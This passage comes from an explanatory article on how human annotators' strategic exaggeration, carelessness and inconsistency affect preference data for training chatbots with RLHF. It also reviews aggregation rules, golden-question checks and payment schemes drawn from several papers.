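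Under this rule, honest labels from Ana and Ben produce the blunt answer 47% of the time. If Ana always picks it, the figure rises to 69%, and she gains about 0.05 points while Ben loses 0.11. But if everyone already picks their favourite every time, Ana can't exaggerate any further. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled training becomes strategyproof in this limit, as does any rule that decides each question by counting how many people favour each side, provided an extra vote never hurts the side it supports. The noise in the Bradley-Terry model lets labels convey the strength of a preference, but it also lets people gain by exaggerating.

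If nine people each gain 0.1 from an answer and the tenth loses 5, a count that ignores the strength of their preferences favours the answer nine to one, even though it does far more harm than good. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from ignoring strength has no upper limit. They then looked for such losses in four sets of human choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. A rule that follows a random annotator lost only a limited fraction of the best possible total, because the data did not show a majority with weak preferences opposing a minority with very strong ones.

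Among the 2,387 annotators of chatbot answers, some still ended up worse off than if the model had chosen at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues can prevent this by setting a minimum for each person and giving extra weight to anyone who would fall below it. This version again uses the strength of people's preferences, so the argument that nobody gains by exaggerating no longer applies. None of these calculations tested whether annotators would misreport.

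If the correct answer eventually becomes known, a platform can reward accuracy instead. Hao and Duan study tasks such as reporting traffic, where road sensors later show who was right. Their platform gives more weight in future rounds to workers whose reports were accurate, and they prove that honest reporting is then in each worker's interest. They measure the platform's regret, here its total loss compared with always trusting the most accurate worker. When the number of rounds grows 100-fold, regret grows at most about 10-fold under their method, but it can grow 100-fold if the platform uses the median or a common statistical method for estimating workers' reliability. The median does badly because it never gives the best worker full credit, even when everyone is honest. Their method doesn't help with questions whose answers can't be checked later, such as whether a poem is too sentimental.

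### Annotators who save effort

Paid annotators are more likely to be careless than strategic. *How Humans Help LLMs* models careless annotators as flipping a coin on some comparisons, and explains why the usual check, comparing their answers with an expert's, works poorly. Suppose a careful annotator prefers answer A 73% of the time and the expert prefers answer B 73% of the time. They agree on only 39% of comparisons. Someone who flips a coin every time agrees with the expert on 50%, and so looks more careful. The paper proposes comparing each annotator's repeated answers to the same question instead. If those answers are independent, the careful annotator gives the same answer twice 61% of the time, while the coin-flipper does so 50% of the time.

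The difference between 61% and 50% is small, so the check needs many repeated questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends mixing in comparisons that have an almost certain answer and look similar to the rest. In one of the paper's models, effort multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula, just as β does. On a close pair with a reward gap of 0.5, an annotator at full effort picks the better answer 62% of the time and one at half effort 56%. With a gap of 4, the figures are 98% and 88%, so the annotator at half effort makes six times as many mistakes. In an experiment on the survey platform Prolific, such questions revealed more about annotators' behaviour than the usual attention checks.

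The company can then pay for measured effort, though annotators will adjust to whatever the payment rewards. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares a fixed bonus for passing a test with pay that rises steadily with the score, measuring how far each leaves the company short of what it could achieve if it could see effort directly. By its formulas, increasing the number of checked answers from 100 to 10,000 divides the shortfall by about 14 with the bonus and by 100 with the steady rate. No other contract reduces the shortfall faster.

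Pay can't be adjusted for chatbot users who compare answers for free. *Users as Annotators* (2025) suggests showing them answers from two models, one known to be better, and placing more trust in users who tend to prefer the better model's answers. A user who answers carefully but has unusual taste could fail this test.

Some labels may not reflect a preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often produce an answer on the spot without holding any opinion. In two datasets, they found that inconsistent annotators added systematic bias as well as random noise. Excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Dropping annotators at random would also reverse some close majorities, so that figure overstates the effect of inconsistency.

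Filtering also favours people who exaggerate. If Ana picks the blunt answer every time, she is perfectly consistent. The developer would instead throw away Ben's labels, because he honestly reports a mild preference and so wavers between the two answers.
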